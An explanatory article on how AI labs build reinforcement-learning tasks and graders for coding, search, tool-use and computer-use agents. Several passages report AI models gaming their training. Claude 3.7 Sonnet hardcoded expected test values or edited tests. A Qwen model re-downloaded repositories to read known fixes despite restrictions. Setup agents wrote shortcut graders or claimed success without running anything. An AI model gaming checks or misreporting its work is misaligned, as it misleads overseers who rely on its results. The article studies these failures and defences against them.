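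Three members of the team gave more detail in *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Edward Sun said they trained the agent with the same RL technique as o1. They put all the tools in one virtual machine, a simulated computer, and gave the model difficult tasks that it could complete only by using them. They rewarded it for completing the tasks correctly and efficiently. Isa Fulford said they trained it for research reports, slide decks, spreadsheets, data analysis and errands such as booking a flight.

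The tools shared one file system, so the agent could download a file in the browser and then edit it from the command line. Chu says the team did not tell the model which tool to use for each task, but let it learn by experimenting. In Sun's example, a user asks the agent to research restaurants and book a table. The trained agent starts with a text browser, which is quick for reading reviews, then switches to a visual browser to look at photos of the food and see which times are free.

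This training was difficult to run. Chu says the team used perhaps thousands of virtual machines, and that websites went down or hit capacity limits when the team sent agents to them, which suggests that at least some of the training took place on real websites. Such failures are a problem for RL because the agent may receive a low score for actions that would normally have worked.

Sun also mentions efficiency, whereas the deep research system card mentions only answers and rubrics. He does not specify whether the team measured efficiency in time, steps or tokens, or how slide decks were judged correct. The interview is weaker evidence than a technical report because the speakers were summarizing from memory for a general audience. But they had worked on the model, and their account is consistent with what OpenAI had written about deep research.

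On BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure information on the web, ChatGPT agent scored 68.9%, about 17 points more than deep research. On SpreadsheetBench, which tests editing of realistic spreadsheets, it scored 45.5% when it could edit the files directly, while people scored 71.3%.

### What Anthropic, xAI and Google disclosed

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, between deep research and o3. It was the company's first model with an extended thinking mode, which Anthropic trained with RL. Anthropic wrote in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that, when developing its reasoning models, it had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and shifted its focus toward tasks that reflect how businesses use language models. The statement gives the company's priorities but no proportions, and "optimized" could refer to any part of development,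 including the choice of data for the model to imitate.

A fault that Anthropic described in Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better evidence of what the RL included. When the model worked as a coding agent, it sometimes cheated on tests. After several failed attempts at a general solution, it might write code that just returned the values the tests expected, or change the tests to match its output. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* attributes this to "reward hacking" during RL, and adds that automated classifiers had found the same pattern in training transcripts. A model can learn this habit from RL only if passing tests earns a reward. The training therefore almost certainly included programming tasks graded by tests, and the habit of editing test files suggests that the model could change files in at least some of them.

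Anthropic reported that it had partly corrected the problem before release, and it continued to test later models for related behavior. For example, it measured how the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaves when the answer to a programming task is already accessible on the computer it is using, such as in a newer version of the software that contains the fix.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) contains the most direct statement from a closed lab that RL had spread beyond its original subjects. The company said it had expanded its verifiable training data "from primarily math and coding data to many more domains." It did not name the domains or describe the graders. It did say that it had trained Grok 4 with RL to use a code interpreter and a web browser, and that it had trained the model to search the social network X.

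xAI ran this training on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 graphics processors, and said that the run used more than ten times as much computation as it had used before. Its plans for later models included moving from "verifiable rewards in controlled domains" to complex real-world problems. In July 2025, then, xAI still regarded its own RL as taking place mostly in controlled settings with checkable results. Later that year it released Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that, in a phrase quoted by Willison (2025), "was trained end-to-end with tool-use reinforcement learning."

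Google's *Gemini 2.5* technical report, published in July 2025, says the company used more computation for RL and changed its algorithms to keep longer runs stable. These changes allowed the models to learn from a wider range of harder environments, some of them "requiring multi-step actions and tool use." Google used verifiable rewards and what it calls "model-based generative rewards," which probably means that a language model wrote an assessment of each response. If so, Google was combining programs and model graders at about the same time as OpenAI.

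The report describes some of the results but does not list the environments or explain which tasks used which reward. Gemini 2.5 can alternate between reasoning and searching, and it issues follow-up queries to check what it has found. For programming, Google assembled a varied set of engineering tasks for the later stages of training. Google lists coding agents that take many steps within a full repository among the uses that benefited, but doesn't specify whether the training tasks took that form. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 34.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 67.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google had also added more code to pre-training, so the gain can't all be attributed to RL.

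Google had trained an earlier generation, Gemini 2.0, to call tools such as Google Search. As with Anthropic's first computer-using model, the description does not specify whether that training used RL. Google also developed a separate model for operating computers, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the model's documentation as last updated on October 7, 2025, almost nine months after CUA launched.

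### The disclosures by date

The table lists the main disclosures from October 2024 to July 2025. Dates are release dates, except for Gemini 2.5, which is dated by its technical report.

| Date | Model | Newly disclosed kind of task | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | Operating simple programs through the screen (use of RL not specified) | Anthropic |
| January 23, 2025 | Computer-Using Agent | Computer use with screenshots, mouse and keyboard | OpenAI |
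| February 2, 2025 | Deep research | Web browsing, data analysis and research reports | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Programming tasks graded by tests (inferred from reward hacking) | Anthropic |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Choosing when to use tools, in a general-purpose model | OpenAI |
| May 16, 2025 | codex-1 | Real-world software engineering | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 | Environments with multi-step actions and tools | *Gemini 2.5* |
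| July 9, 2025 | Grok 4 | Checkable tasks in unnamed new domains, web browsing | xAI |
| July 17, 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Work across several tools, including slides and spreadsheets | Sequoia Capital |

The documents help date the training of some of these models. OpenAI had applied RL to browsing tasks by February 2, 2025, ten weeks before it released o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained on web pages published as late as November 2024. RL normally comes after most of the pre-training, so the RL that taught it to cheat on tests probably took place between about November 2024 and February 2025. By the same reasoning, Google probably did most of the RL for Gemini 2.5 after January 2025, when the model's pre-training data ends.

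OpenAI and Anthropic had probably begun RL on at least some of these newer tasks by the winter of 2024–25, while outsiders were still working out how o1 had learned to solve math problems. They may have begun earlier. OpenAI taught o1 to run its own code in 2024 but has not said whether it used RL to do so, and Anthropic has not said whether it used RL when it first trained Claude to use a computer.

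## How did coding tasks grow from puzzles to whole repositories?

OpenAI trained codex-1 on real-world coding tasks but did not explain how it built them. The most detailed public accounts come from Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Between late 2025 and late 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi described how they turned public software projects into tens of thousands of training tasks, and later hundreds of thousands.

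### From one program to a whole project

In a contest problem, the model reads a statement and writes one program, and a grader runs that program on inputs the model has not seen. DeepCoder, one of the training sets in *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), has 24,000 such problems with at least five tests each. The reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The program needs no other files, so the grader can run it almost anywhere.

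To fix a bug in a real project, the model starts with a user's complaint, which may describe a symptom without its cause, and the project's repository, the folder that holds all its code. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, collected tasks in which the average repository had about 970 files, not counting tests, and 340,000 lines of code. On average, the human fix changed about 70 lines in two or three files, so the model first has to find the right place to edit. Grading is also harder, because a project runs only with the right versions of the other software it relies on, and its tests have to check both that the bug is fixed and that the behavior that already worked still does.

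DeepSeek had mostly left software engineering tasks out of R1's training because the tests ran too slowly. Installing the projects so that their tests would run was another obstacle. Pan and colleagues gathered 64,689 bug reports and fixes from 358 Python projects, but set up working installations for only 11 of them. This took about 200 hours of human work and produced 2,438 tasks, which formed the first public training environment of this kind. At that rate, 800,000 tasks would take about 66,000 hours. The researchers used the tasks for imitation rather than RL. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, kept 491 successful attempts, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

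### Turning an old fix into a task

DeepSeek automated the installation for V3.2. Its raw material came from GitHub, where users report a bug by opening an issue, and a developer proposes a fix in a pull request, which the project's maintainers review before they merge it. A careful pull request contains a change to the code, called a patch, and new tests that check for the bug. Together with the issue, it supplies a prompt, a known solution and a grader. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes four steps:

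1. DeepSeek collected millions of pairs of issues and pull requests.
2. Simple rules and a language model discarded pairs that lacked a reasonable description of the problem, a related fix or tests.
3. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 installed each project, sorted out its dependencies and got its tests to run. The tests reported their results in one standard format, so the same software could read them for any programming language.
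4. The pipeline applied the known fix and compared the test results before and after. It kept the task only if at least one failing test now passed and no passing test now failed.

In an invented example, a small Python library calculates when subscriptions expire. A user reports that it crashes when a customer buys a one-year subscription on February 29, 2024. The code keeps the day and month and adds one to the year, but February 29, 2025 does not exist. The maintainers' fix uses February 28 instead whenever the expiry year has no leap day. The table shows the results of four tests on the original code, the maintainers' version and three attempts by a model in training.

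| Test | Original code | Known fix | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `test_leap_day_one_year` | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `test_leap_day_four_years` | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `test_ordinary_date` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `test_reminder_email` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reward | | | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pipeline keeps this task because the known fix makes one failing test pass and breaks no others. If `test_reminder_email` had failed on the second run, perhaps because it needs a live mail server, the pipeline would have dropped the task.

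In training, the model receives the issue and the original code. Attempt A changes February 29 to February 28 in every case. This stops the crash, but a four-year subscription that should end on February 29, 2028 now ends a day early. Attempt B follows the same rule as the maintainers. Attempt C adds a special case only for subscriptions bought on February 29, 2024. It earns the full reward, although the library will crash again for a customer who buys a one-year subscription on the next leap day.

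DeepSeek built tens of thousands of these environments in languages including Python, Java, C++ and Go, and V3.2's training drew on 24,667 code tasks.

Giving partial credit for the share of tests that pass works badly, because a model can score well by doing nothing. In the example, it would pass three tests out of four. In Pan and colleagues' tasks, the known fix turned an average of 10 tests out of 761 from failing to passing. If the rest already passed, doing nothing would score nearly 99%. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe, though it gives a nearly correct patch the same score as a useless one. The paper instead proposes grouping tests that reject the same patches, so that a hundred trivial tests count about as much as one, and giving the most weight to groups that few attempts pass.

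### When the grader takes a shortcut

Comparing a grader's results before and after the fix does not always catch a bad grader. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) had an agent install each project and write a script that should fail on the buggy code and pass on the repaired code. Some agents wrote scripts that only searched the source files for a line from the known fix, which distinguished the two versions without running the program. In RL, such a script would reward a patch that contained the expected text even if the code did not work.

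The Alibaba team had a language model read every script and reject those that took this shortcut, and the agent then had to try again. On a test set of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that distinguished the two versions 85% of the time, but only 78% without cheating. The team's own much smaller model, trained for this job, also reached 78%. Its success rate was only 57.5% on C and C++ projects, where installation is often more complicated.

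The team started with 33.3 million pull requests, narrowed them to about a million candidates, and ended up with 807,693 tasks from nearly 53,000 repositories. Some of these tasks still had vague descriptions or tests that did not match the request. The team built another agent to judge task quality, and it agreed with human labels about 79% of the time.

A count like this includes tasks that weren't used for RL. Chen and colleagues first used their environments to collect 500,000 successful attempts by an older Qwen model, then trained a newer one to predict those attempts, without RL. Before the RL runs, they removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model being trained. RL then raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from about 32% to 42% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the bug-fixing benchmark that covers several programming languages.

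### Planting bugs in working code

Mining works only where somebody has already reported and fixed a bug. The other approach is to take a project that passes its tests and break it on purpose. Alibaba's Qwen team used both approaches for the coding model described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026).

The team began with public collections of projects that other researchers had already installed. It introduced bugs by having a model rewrite some of the code and by applying fixed rules. It kept a bug only if existing tests failed with it and passed once it was undone. The model that had to fix the bug received a matching issue description. The team removed the test files that exposed the bug so that this model could not work out the answer from them.

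In the subscription library, the pipeline might change the code to send the reminder email seven days after a subscription expires instead of seven days before. `test_reminder_email` would then fail, and the issue might read "Customers are getting renewal reminders too late." One installation can support many such tasks, and the correct fix is always known because it is the original code. But Chen and colleagues argue that synthetic tasks miss some of the complexity of real software issues.

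The Qwen team reports about 800,000 tasks in at least nine programming languages and says it made them by planting bugs. But that number is almost the same as the 807,693 tasks that Chen and colleagues mined from pull requests, and the Qwen team used their pipeline for its mined tasks. Alibaba may have had two collections of nearly equal size, or the Qwen report may give the total for the wrong method, so adding the two figures could count the same tasks twice.

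For RL, the team estimated how often the model already passed each task, then removed easy tasks and tasks where failures were noise. It rewarded the final result and penalized running out of turns and writing commands in the wrong format. During training, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130.

Another weakness of mined tasks is that the answer is often on the internet. The Qwen team had removed the links between each local copy and its project on GitHub, along with records of later changes. But as training went on, the model learned to reconnect the copy or download the project again, and then read the fix. The team couldn't cut off the network entirely because agents need it to install packages and read documentation, so it blocked any command that combined a link to a repository with a download tool. It found no more such cheating when it inspected attempts by hand.

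### Running the tasks at scale

Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and electronics company, published similar methods in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). Xiaomi trained the model on more than 100,000 code tasks, based largely on GitHub issues. The model could read and edit files and run commands, and tests determined its reward. Xiaomi's automated setup succeeded for 70% of the projects it tried, across eight programming languages. The cluster behind it ran more than 10,000 pods at once, each made up of one or more containers that run together.

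This capacity lets thousands of slow test suites run at once, which eases the problem DeepSeek had with R1. Alibaba's system also let attempts finish at different times, so a few long ones did not hold up the others.

Xiaomi kept the agent's tools simple and did not prescribe a way of working, because it wanted the model to discover good habits during training. The model could run a shell command, replace text in a file or declare the task finished. A specialist model trained with RL reached 74.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 67.8% for the general model before it learned from the specialists. Xiaomi also reports gains outside coding.

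The company also built about 30,000 command-line tasks from programmers' questions on Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange. It turned each question into a problem with its own container and tests, so these tasks did not need an existing pull request.

### What passing the tests leaves out

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes every test. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches written by AI models. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that their projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR adjusted the results for their strictness. After that adjustment, they would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

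Some patches passed the tests but did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Current models may do better, and the models in the study had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. Still, the study shows that a reward based only on tests gives the same score to code a maintainer would accept and code they would send back.

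Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public tasks drawn from the history of software projects, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the prompt, such as a particular way of implementing a feature. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution.

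SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark, but training tasks mined the same way probably have the same faults, and people check them less closely. In RL, the model learns nothing from a task if the test is too strict for any attempt to pass. If one attempt happens to guess the hidden detail, training reinforces the guess. A test that checks too little rewards work like attempt C.

Researchers have tried several remedies, including making the model better at testing. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), the model writes both a patch and a test for it, and the reward depends on whether the patch is correct and whether the test catches faulty versions of the fix. For the subscription bug, a good test would try several leap years, and attempt C would fail it.

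Another remedy is a rubric, which OpenAI had already used to grade deep research's reports. The system in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) writes a new rubric for each issue. The rubric can cover which files the fix should touch, what behavior it must preserve, and whether the agent wasted steps by repeating a failed check. The weighted criteria guide the agent during the attempt instead of only at the end. Rubrics can also be wrong. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that they exposed failures the tests missed, but that some demanded too much or contradicted the tests. That project used rubrics to choose among finished patches and left training with them to future work.

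Web pages need a different kind of grader because much of their quality is visible only on a screen. Xiaomi's software opened the generated page in a browser and recorded a video, and a model scored the video for how the page looked and whether it worked.

Refactoring, or reorganizing code without changing what it does, is especially hard to grade with tests. The tests should pass both before and after, so they can detect damage but not improvement. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an internal evaluation that included refactoring. DeepSeek collected about 200 tasks from its engineers' own work, kept 30 after checking their quality, and had people write a rubric for each. It used the tasks to compare finished models, not to train them. In the lab reports on repository tasks, tests remain the main source of reward.

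### Agents that build tasks

By September 2026, when DeepSeek put V4.1-Flash into service, its models were doing most of the work of building tasks, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes. The tasks came from public GitHub repositories with enough stars, which users give to projects they like, and from sessions in which DeepSeek's employees and outside partners had used a coding agent for their own work. DeepSeek kept the sessions that were especially complex or in which the model had done badly, so the new tasks concentrated on the model's weaknesses.

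The first agent checks whether a project can run in a container and whether software can verify the results. It picks a starting point, which may be a moment in a session or a past version of the code, and designs several substantial tasks. It also lists what a grader should check, including which behavior should start working and which should keep working.

For the subscription library, the task might be to add a way to pause a subscription. A new test would check that a 30-day pause moves the expiry date by 30 days, and existing tests would check that other subscriptions expire as before. V3.2's pipeline could only reuse changes that developers had already made, but this one can create tasks for features that nobody has requested or built.

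A second agent installs the software, writes the tests and the task description, and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several other agents then attempt the task. An inspector reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the description and ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task, or adjusts a requirement that is too easy or too hard, and the task goes through the checks again.

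Letting agents attempt each task before it enters training is a sensible response to the faults OpenAI found. A test that demands an unstated detail is hard to spot by reading it, but easier to spot when several reasonable solutions fail for the same reason. DeepSeek also reviews tasks again when later training runs produce new attempts, and it trains the model to build better tasks by using their difficulty and correctness as rewards. However, its description of the pipeline doesn't include figures for how many coding tasks were produced or how many faults the inspectors missed. If the builder and the inspector run on similar models, they may overlook the same mistakes.

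V4.1 needed far more computing infrastructure than the earlier projects. DeepSeek reports needing millions of sandboxes at once across all its agent training, and it raised the number of containers each machine could run from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. If an agent crashed its own sandbox, for example by deleting system files, DeepSeek counted the attempt as a failure.

### Training in several scaffolds

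A model trained with one scaffold can do worse in another, because each has its own instructions, tools and command format. The Qwen team trained models on recorded attempts from different scaffolds. Those trained on attempts from OpenHands, a scaffold specialized for software engineering, did poorly in SWE-agent, while those trained on attempts from SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* also reports that GPT-5.2 wrote commands in the required format 84% of the time in one scaffold and 14% in another.

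Developers first dealt with this by giving models more varied examples to imitate. *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou that was trained on examples collected through four coding tools, including Claude Code and Cline. The Qwen team varied the command formats in its data, and scores on SWE-bench Verified rose with the number of formats even though the amount of data stayed the same.

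DeepSeek extended the idea to RL, training V4.1-Flash jointly across several versions of Claude Code, and across a mixture of OpenCode, Pi and its own DeepSeek Harness. Each scaffold ran unmodified in its sandbox, while a separate program translated its records into a common format for the training software. DeepSeek also merged the weights of models from different runs and trained the merged model further.

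The table shows how the finished model did in eight configurations on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. The second column marks the scaffolds that DeepSeek names in its description of the RL runs.

| Scaffold | Named in RL training | DeepSWE v1.1 (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | No | 74.2 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Yes | 72.6 | 90.6 |
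| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | Yes | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| Claude Code | Yes | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | Yes | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Pi | Yes | 66.2 | 86.1 |
| Codex | No | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenCode | Yes | 65.5 | 85.0 |

DeepSeek concludes that the model's skills carry over well between scaffolds, and links this to the variety in its training data. The scores fit that view, since the two scaffolds DeepSeek does not name came first and second to last on DeepSWE. But all eight rows test the same model, so they can't separate the effect of varied training from that of a stronger model overall. Scores on DeepSWE still varied by almost nine points between scaffolds, and on both benchmarks the two best scores came from mini-SWE and the Minimal mode of DeepSeek's own harness.

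## How are search, office and computer-use tasks built for training?

Bug-fixing tasks can reuse tests that programmers have already written, but web searches, hotel bookings and expense reports don't come with tests. A developer training a model on such work has to make the grader, and often the environment too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* breaks down the agent tasks DeepSeek used for RL.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment | Source of prompts |
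|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | Real web search | Models wrote them |
| Code repositories | 24,667 | Real | Internet |
| Problems solved with a code notebook | 5,908 | Real | Internet |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Synthetic | Models wrote them |

Search tasks made up 59% of the total, although the counts don't show how much computation each group received.

### Search questions

A good search question is hard to answer but has a short answer that a grader can check. DeepSeek started from people, places and things that few web pages mention. A model is unlikely to remember much about them, so it has to search. Several agents then turned each one into a question:

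1. A question-writing agent explored the subject with search tools and combined what it found into a question and an answer. DeepSeek could adjust how widely and how deeply it searched.
2. Other agents, running on different versions of the model with different instructions, tried to answer the question.
3. A verification agent with its own search tools checked all the answers several times.
4. The pipeline kept the question only if the original answer was correct and all the other agents' answers were wrong.

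In an invented example, the subject is an obscure bridge engineer. The question-writing agent learns that the engineer trained as a clockmaker and built the first iron bridge in a small town, and that the town's museum opened in 1974. It asks, "When did the museum open in the town whose first iron bridge was built by a former clockmaker?" The answer is a single year, but a solver has to identify an engineer and a town that the question doesn't name. If any of the other agents answers 1974, the question is too easy and is removed. The same rule removes an ambiguous question, because an agent that finds a second town fitting the description also gives a right answer.

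Requiring every solver to fail can be compatible with the need for a mixed pass rate, because a few failures don't mean a question is impossible. A model that answers a question correctly 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing five attempts in a row. DeepSeek does not specify how many solvers it used.

It also added requests from its existing RL data for which searching gave a measurable benefit, and scored those answers with rubrics.

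Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes another way to make questions harder. The developers used web searches to build a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people, places and things, and added tables from real websites. They wrote a question from one part of the network, then made its clues vaguer, for example by merging entities with similar attributes. In the bridge example, "a former clockmaker" might become "a former craftsman," which would leave many more engineers to rule out.

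The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Alibaba removed the questions that its starting model always or never answered correctly. As RL progressed, the training software replaced questions the model had mastered with ones it could now sometimes answer.

Training on the live web is awkward because search services can be slow, fail or return inconsistent results, and every query costs money. Alibaba therefore tested its methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2024, with its own search tools and questions, before the final training on the real web. During that final training, its software saved earlier results, retried failed calls and switched to backup services. Alibaba concluded that the quality of the data and the stability of the environment mattered more than the choice of RL algorithm.

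### Databases, tools and checking programs

For general tool use, DeepSeek had an agent build both the environment and the task. The agent received a category, such as planning a trip, and a sandbox with a command line and a search tool. It collected or generated data, stored it in a database, and wrote tools for looking things up.

Next, the agent wrote a simple task and two programs, one to solve the task and one to check the solution. The solving program could call the tools and perform logical steps but could not read the database directly, which ensured that the tools were sufficient for the task. If the solution failed the check, the agent revised either program until the solution passed. It then made the task harder in rounds, updating both programs each time and adding tools when the existing ones were no longer enough.

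DeepSeek published one of the resulting tasks. A user wants a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou, with a city, a hotel, an attraction and two restaurants for each day. No city, hotel, attraction or restaurant may appear twice, and everything must be in the city where the user stays that day. On the second day, the price of the hotel determines the other limits, in Chinese yuan:

| Hotel price on day 2 | Both meals together | Restaurant ratings | Attraction ticket |
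|---|---|---|---|
| 800 or more | Under 350 | Both at least 4.0 | Under 120 |
| 500 to 800 | No limit | At least one 4.0 or higher | Under 180 |
| 200 to 500 | No limit | At least one 3.2 or higher | No limit |

Three invented plans for that day show how the choices interact.

| Plan | Hotel | Meals | Ratings | Ticket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 850 | 360 | 4.2 and 4.1 | 100 | Fails, meals cost too much |
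| B | 850 | 330 | 4.2 and 3.9 | 100 | Fails, one rating is too low |
| C | 650 | 360 | 4.2 and 3.9 | 100 | Passes |

Plan C has the more expensive meals from plan A and the lower-rated restaurant from plan B, but it passes because its cheaper hotel changes the rules it has to meet.

A program can check a finished itinerary almost instantly by looking up the 12 hotels, restaurants and attractions to confirm their cities, searching for repeats, and applying one row of the table. Finding an itinerary takes more work. If there were 10 cities, each with 10 hotels, 20 restaurants and 10 attractions, the model could make about 40 quadrillion three-day plans. It would not need to try them all, because it can plan each day separately once it has chosen three different cities. But most of DeepSeek's tools return information about one city or one place at a time, so the model still needs many calls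 to gather the prices and ratings.

The checking program can enforce only the requirements that somebody wrote down. The request sets no limit on travel between cities, so an itinerary that crossed China every day could presumably earn the full reward.

### One success in 100 attempts

DeepSeek ran RL on these tasks and kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

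A task that the model never solves gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. It may also be faulty. The solving program shows that a solution exists, but the request might leave out a detail that the checking program requires. One success is evidence that a model can solve the task from the request alone.

The filter lets through many hard tasks. A task with a 3% pass rate has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a task with a 1% pass rate has a 63% chance. The filter does not catch checking programs that accept bad answers, because accepting bad answers only makes success more likely.

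To measure how hard the tasks were, DeepSeek tested several models on 50 of them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the model that had built the tasks, solved 12% on the first attempt, while GPT-5 solved 62%. With four attempts, GPT-5 reached 82%, so most of the tasks were solvable but hard.

DeepSeek then trained a model with RL on only these synthetic tasks. Its scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks with environments it had not trained in. V3.2-Exp, trained with RL only on search and code, showed no such improvement. This suggests that tool use needs its own training tasks, although V3.2-Exp was an earlier release and may have differed in other ways.

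### Simulated tools and imitation business software

Moonshot AI had already built tool-use tasks for *Kimi K2* (2025). It collected more than 3,000 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside software. It also had models invent more than 20,000 others, in fields from financial trading to robot control. Moonshot combined these tools with different instructions to create thousands of agents, and wrote tasks and rubrics for each.

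Language models played users with different personalities and speaking styles. A simulator responded to the tool calls, kept track of their effects, and sometimes returned a partial failure or an unusual result. For programming, where accuracy mattered more, Moonshot ran real code in sandboxes. Another model checked each attempt against the rubric and discarded those that failed.

Before RL, Moonshot trained the model to imitate the successful attempts. The RL tasks it describes are mostly of other kinds, such as math, logic, programming and following complex instructions. The pipeline therefore shows how a lab could create varied tool-use tasks in mid-2025, but it isn't evidence that Moonshot used all 23,000 tools for RL.

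DeepSeek's functions read from a database, so they return the same hotel price every time, but somebody has to write them. Moonshot's simulator can imitate a tool from its description, but it might confirm a booking at a hotel that it had earlier listed as full.

By September 2026, DeepSeek was basing its imitation tools on records of people using the real ones. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, employees and outside partners used the latest model in their ordinary work and could choose to send back records and feedback. DeepSeek used the interfaces in these records to build imitations of common business applications and more specialized internal systems. It copied the real tools' input and output formats and the limits on what each tool would accept.

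DeepSeek also collected reports of the model's failures and rebuilt the situations in which they occurred. If a model had updated the wrong customer's record, for example, the pipeline could recreate the tools, the conversation and the confusing records, and the model could practice the same job until it succeeded. These tasks are more like real work than an invented trip to Hangzhou is. But they can reflect only the work of people who chose to take part, and DeepSeek doesn't say how many environments it built this way.

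### Copies of websites and applications

An agent that uses a computer through its screen, such as OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, needs programs and websites to practice on. Live ones are risky because an agent could place an order, send a message or delete a file. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives cost, privacy and the difficulty of repeating the same situation as further reasons to use copies instead. Repeating the same situation matters for RL because GRPO compares several attempts that should start from the same state.

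*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) uses a model to write small web versions of applications. The model's instructions require working text boxes that accept any input. They also require realistic wrong options beside the right one in every list, so that an agent can't succeed by clicking the only item on the page. Each site stores its data in memory, tracks the agent's progress, and prints the reward where the agent cannot see it.

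The agent may see the copy as a screenshot, as a text description of the page's buttons, links and fields, or both. The agent can use the text to pick a button by its label. With a screenshot, it has to find the button and choose where to click, which is harder but also works for desktop programs that don't provide such a description.

Most graders for these tasks check the final result, not the steps the agent took. For example, an agent in a copy of an online shop may have to change the delivery address on order 1042. It can find the order through a menu or the search box. When it stops, a program looks up the order in the shop's database and compares the address with the one in the instructions. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) uses this method because the same database always gives the same score, without a model having to judge it.

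As with code repositories, each attempt needs its own copy of the environment. *MCP-Universe RL* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model this way on synthetic shopping, finance and customer-record applications. The model's success rate during training rose from about 48% to 55%, a smaller gain than on bug fixing or web research, where it started much lower.

A final check gives the agent no credit for partial progress. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) therefore adds rewards for intermediate conditions that a program can verify. For the address change, these might be opening the right order, entering a valid address, saving it to the database and showing it on the page. With equal weights, each would add 0.25 to the progress score. The agent receives the change in that score as a reward, so it loses the credit if it undoes a step. It also receives a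 small penalty for every action.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) keeps the simpler method for a large computer-use model. Each task has an instruction, a starting state that the software can reproduce and a program that scores the final state between 0 and 1. In the last round of RL, the score on tasks held out from training rose from 0.734 to 0.770. The gain is modest, but the model had already been through earlier rounds. It probably looks slightly larger than it was, because the developers picked the checkpoint with the highest score on those held-out tasks.

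### Turning real software into environments

A small replica leaves out much of what makes professional software difficult. For *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) installed real programs instead. They used US data on jobs and wages to estimate which software matters most to the economy, and excluded anything that required a paid license, an online account or special hardware. The 200 applications they chose include tools for astronomy, medical imaging and managing drone flights.

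Three scripts define each environment. The first installs the program, the second adds realistic data and settings, and the third prepares the starting point for one task. Tasks can share the first two scripts, so adding a task usually means writing only the third.

A coding agent writes the scripts, but it often stops too early. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the agent would use placeholder data, leave the program on a setup screen, or report success without running anything. They made it provide screenshots and logs, which a second agent reviewed using a checklist of possible faults. The first agent then fixed the problems the second one found.

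An expensive agent created five tasks for each application by running the software, and a cheaper model then wrote 75 more, using those five as examples. An automated check opened each new task to see whether the screen matched the instructions. Of the tasks based on examples, 89% passed, compared with 55% of those written without examples. The final collection has 12,103 tasks.

In one task, the agent has to add up SkyHigh Surveyors' flying time in October 2023. The setup script created two flights for the company that month, one of 45 minutes and one of 90, along with flights in other months and by other companies. The grader therefore checks for an answer of 135 minutes, which the agent has to work out from the program.

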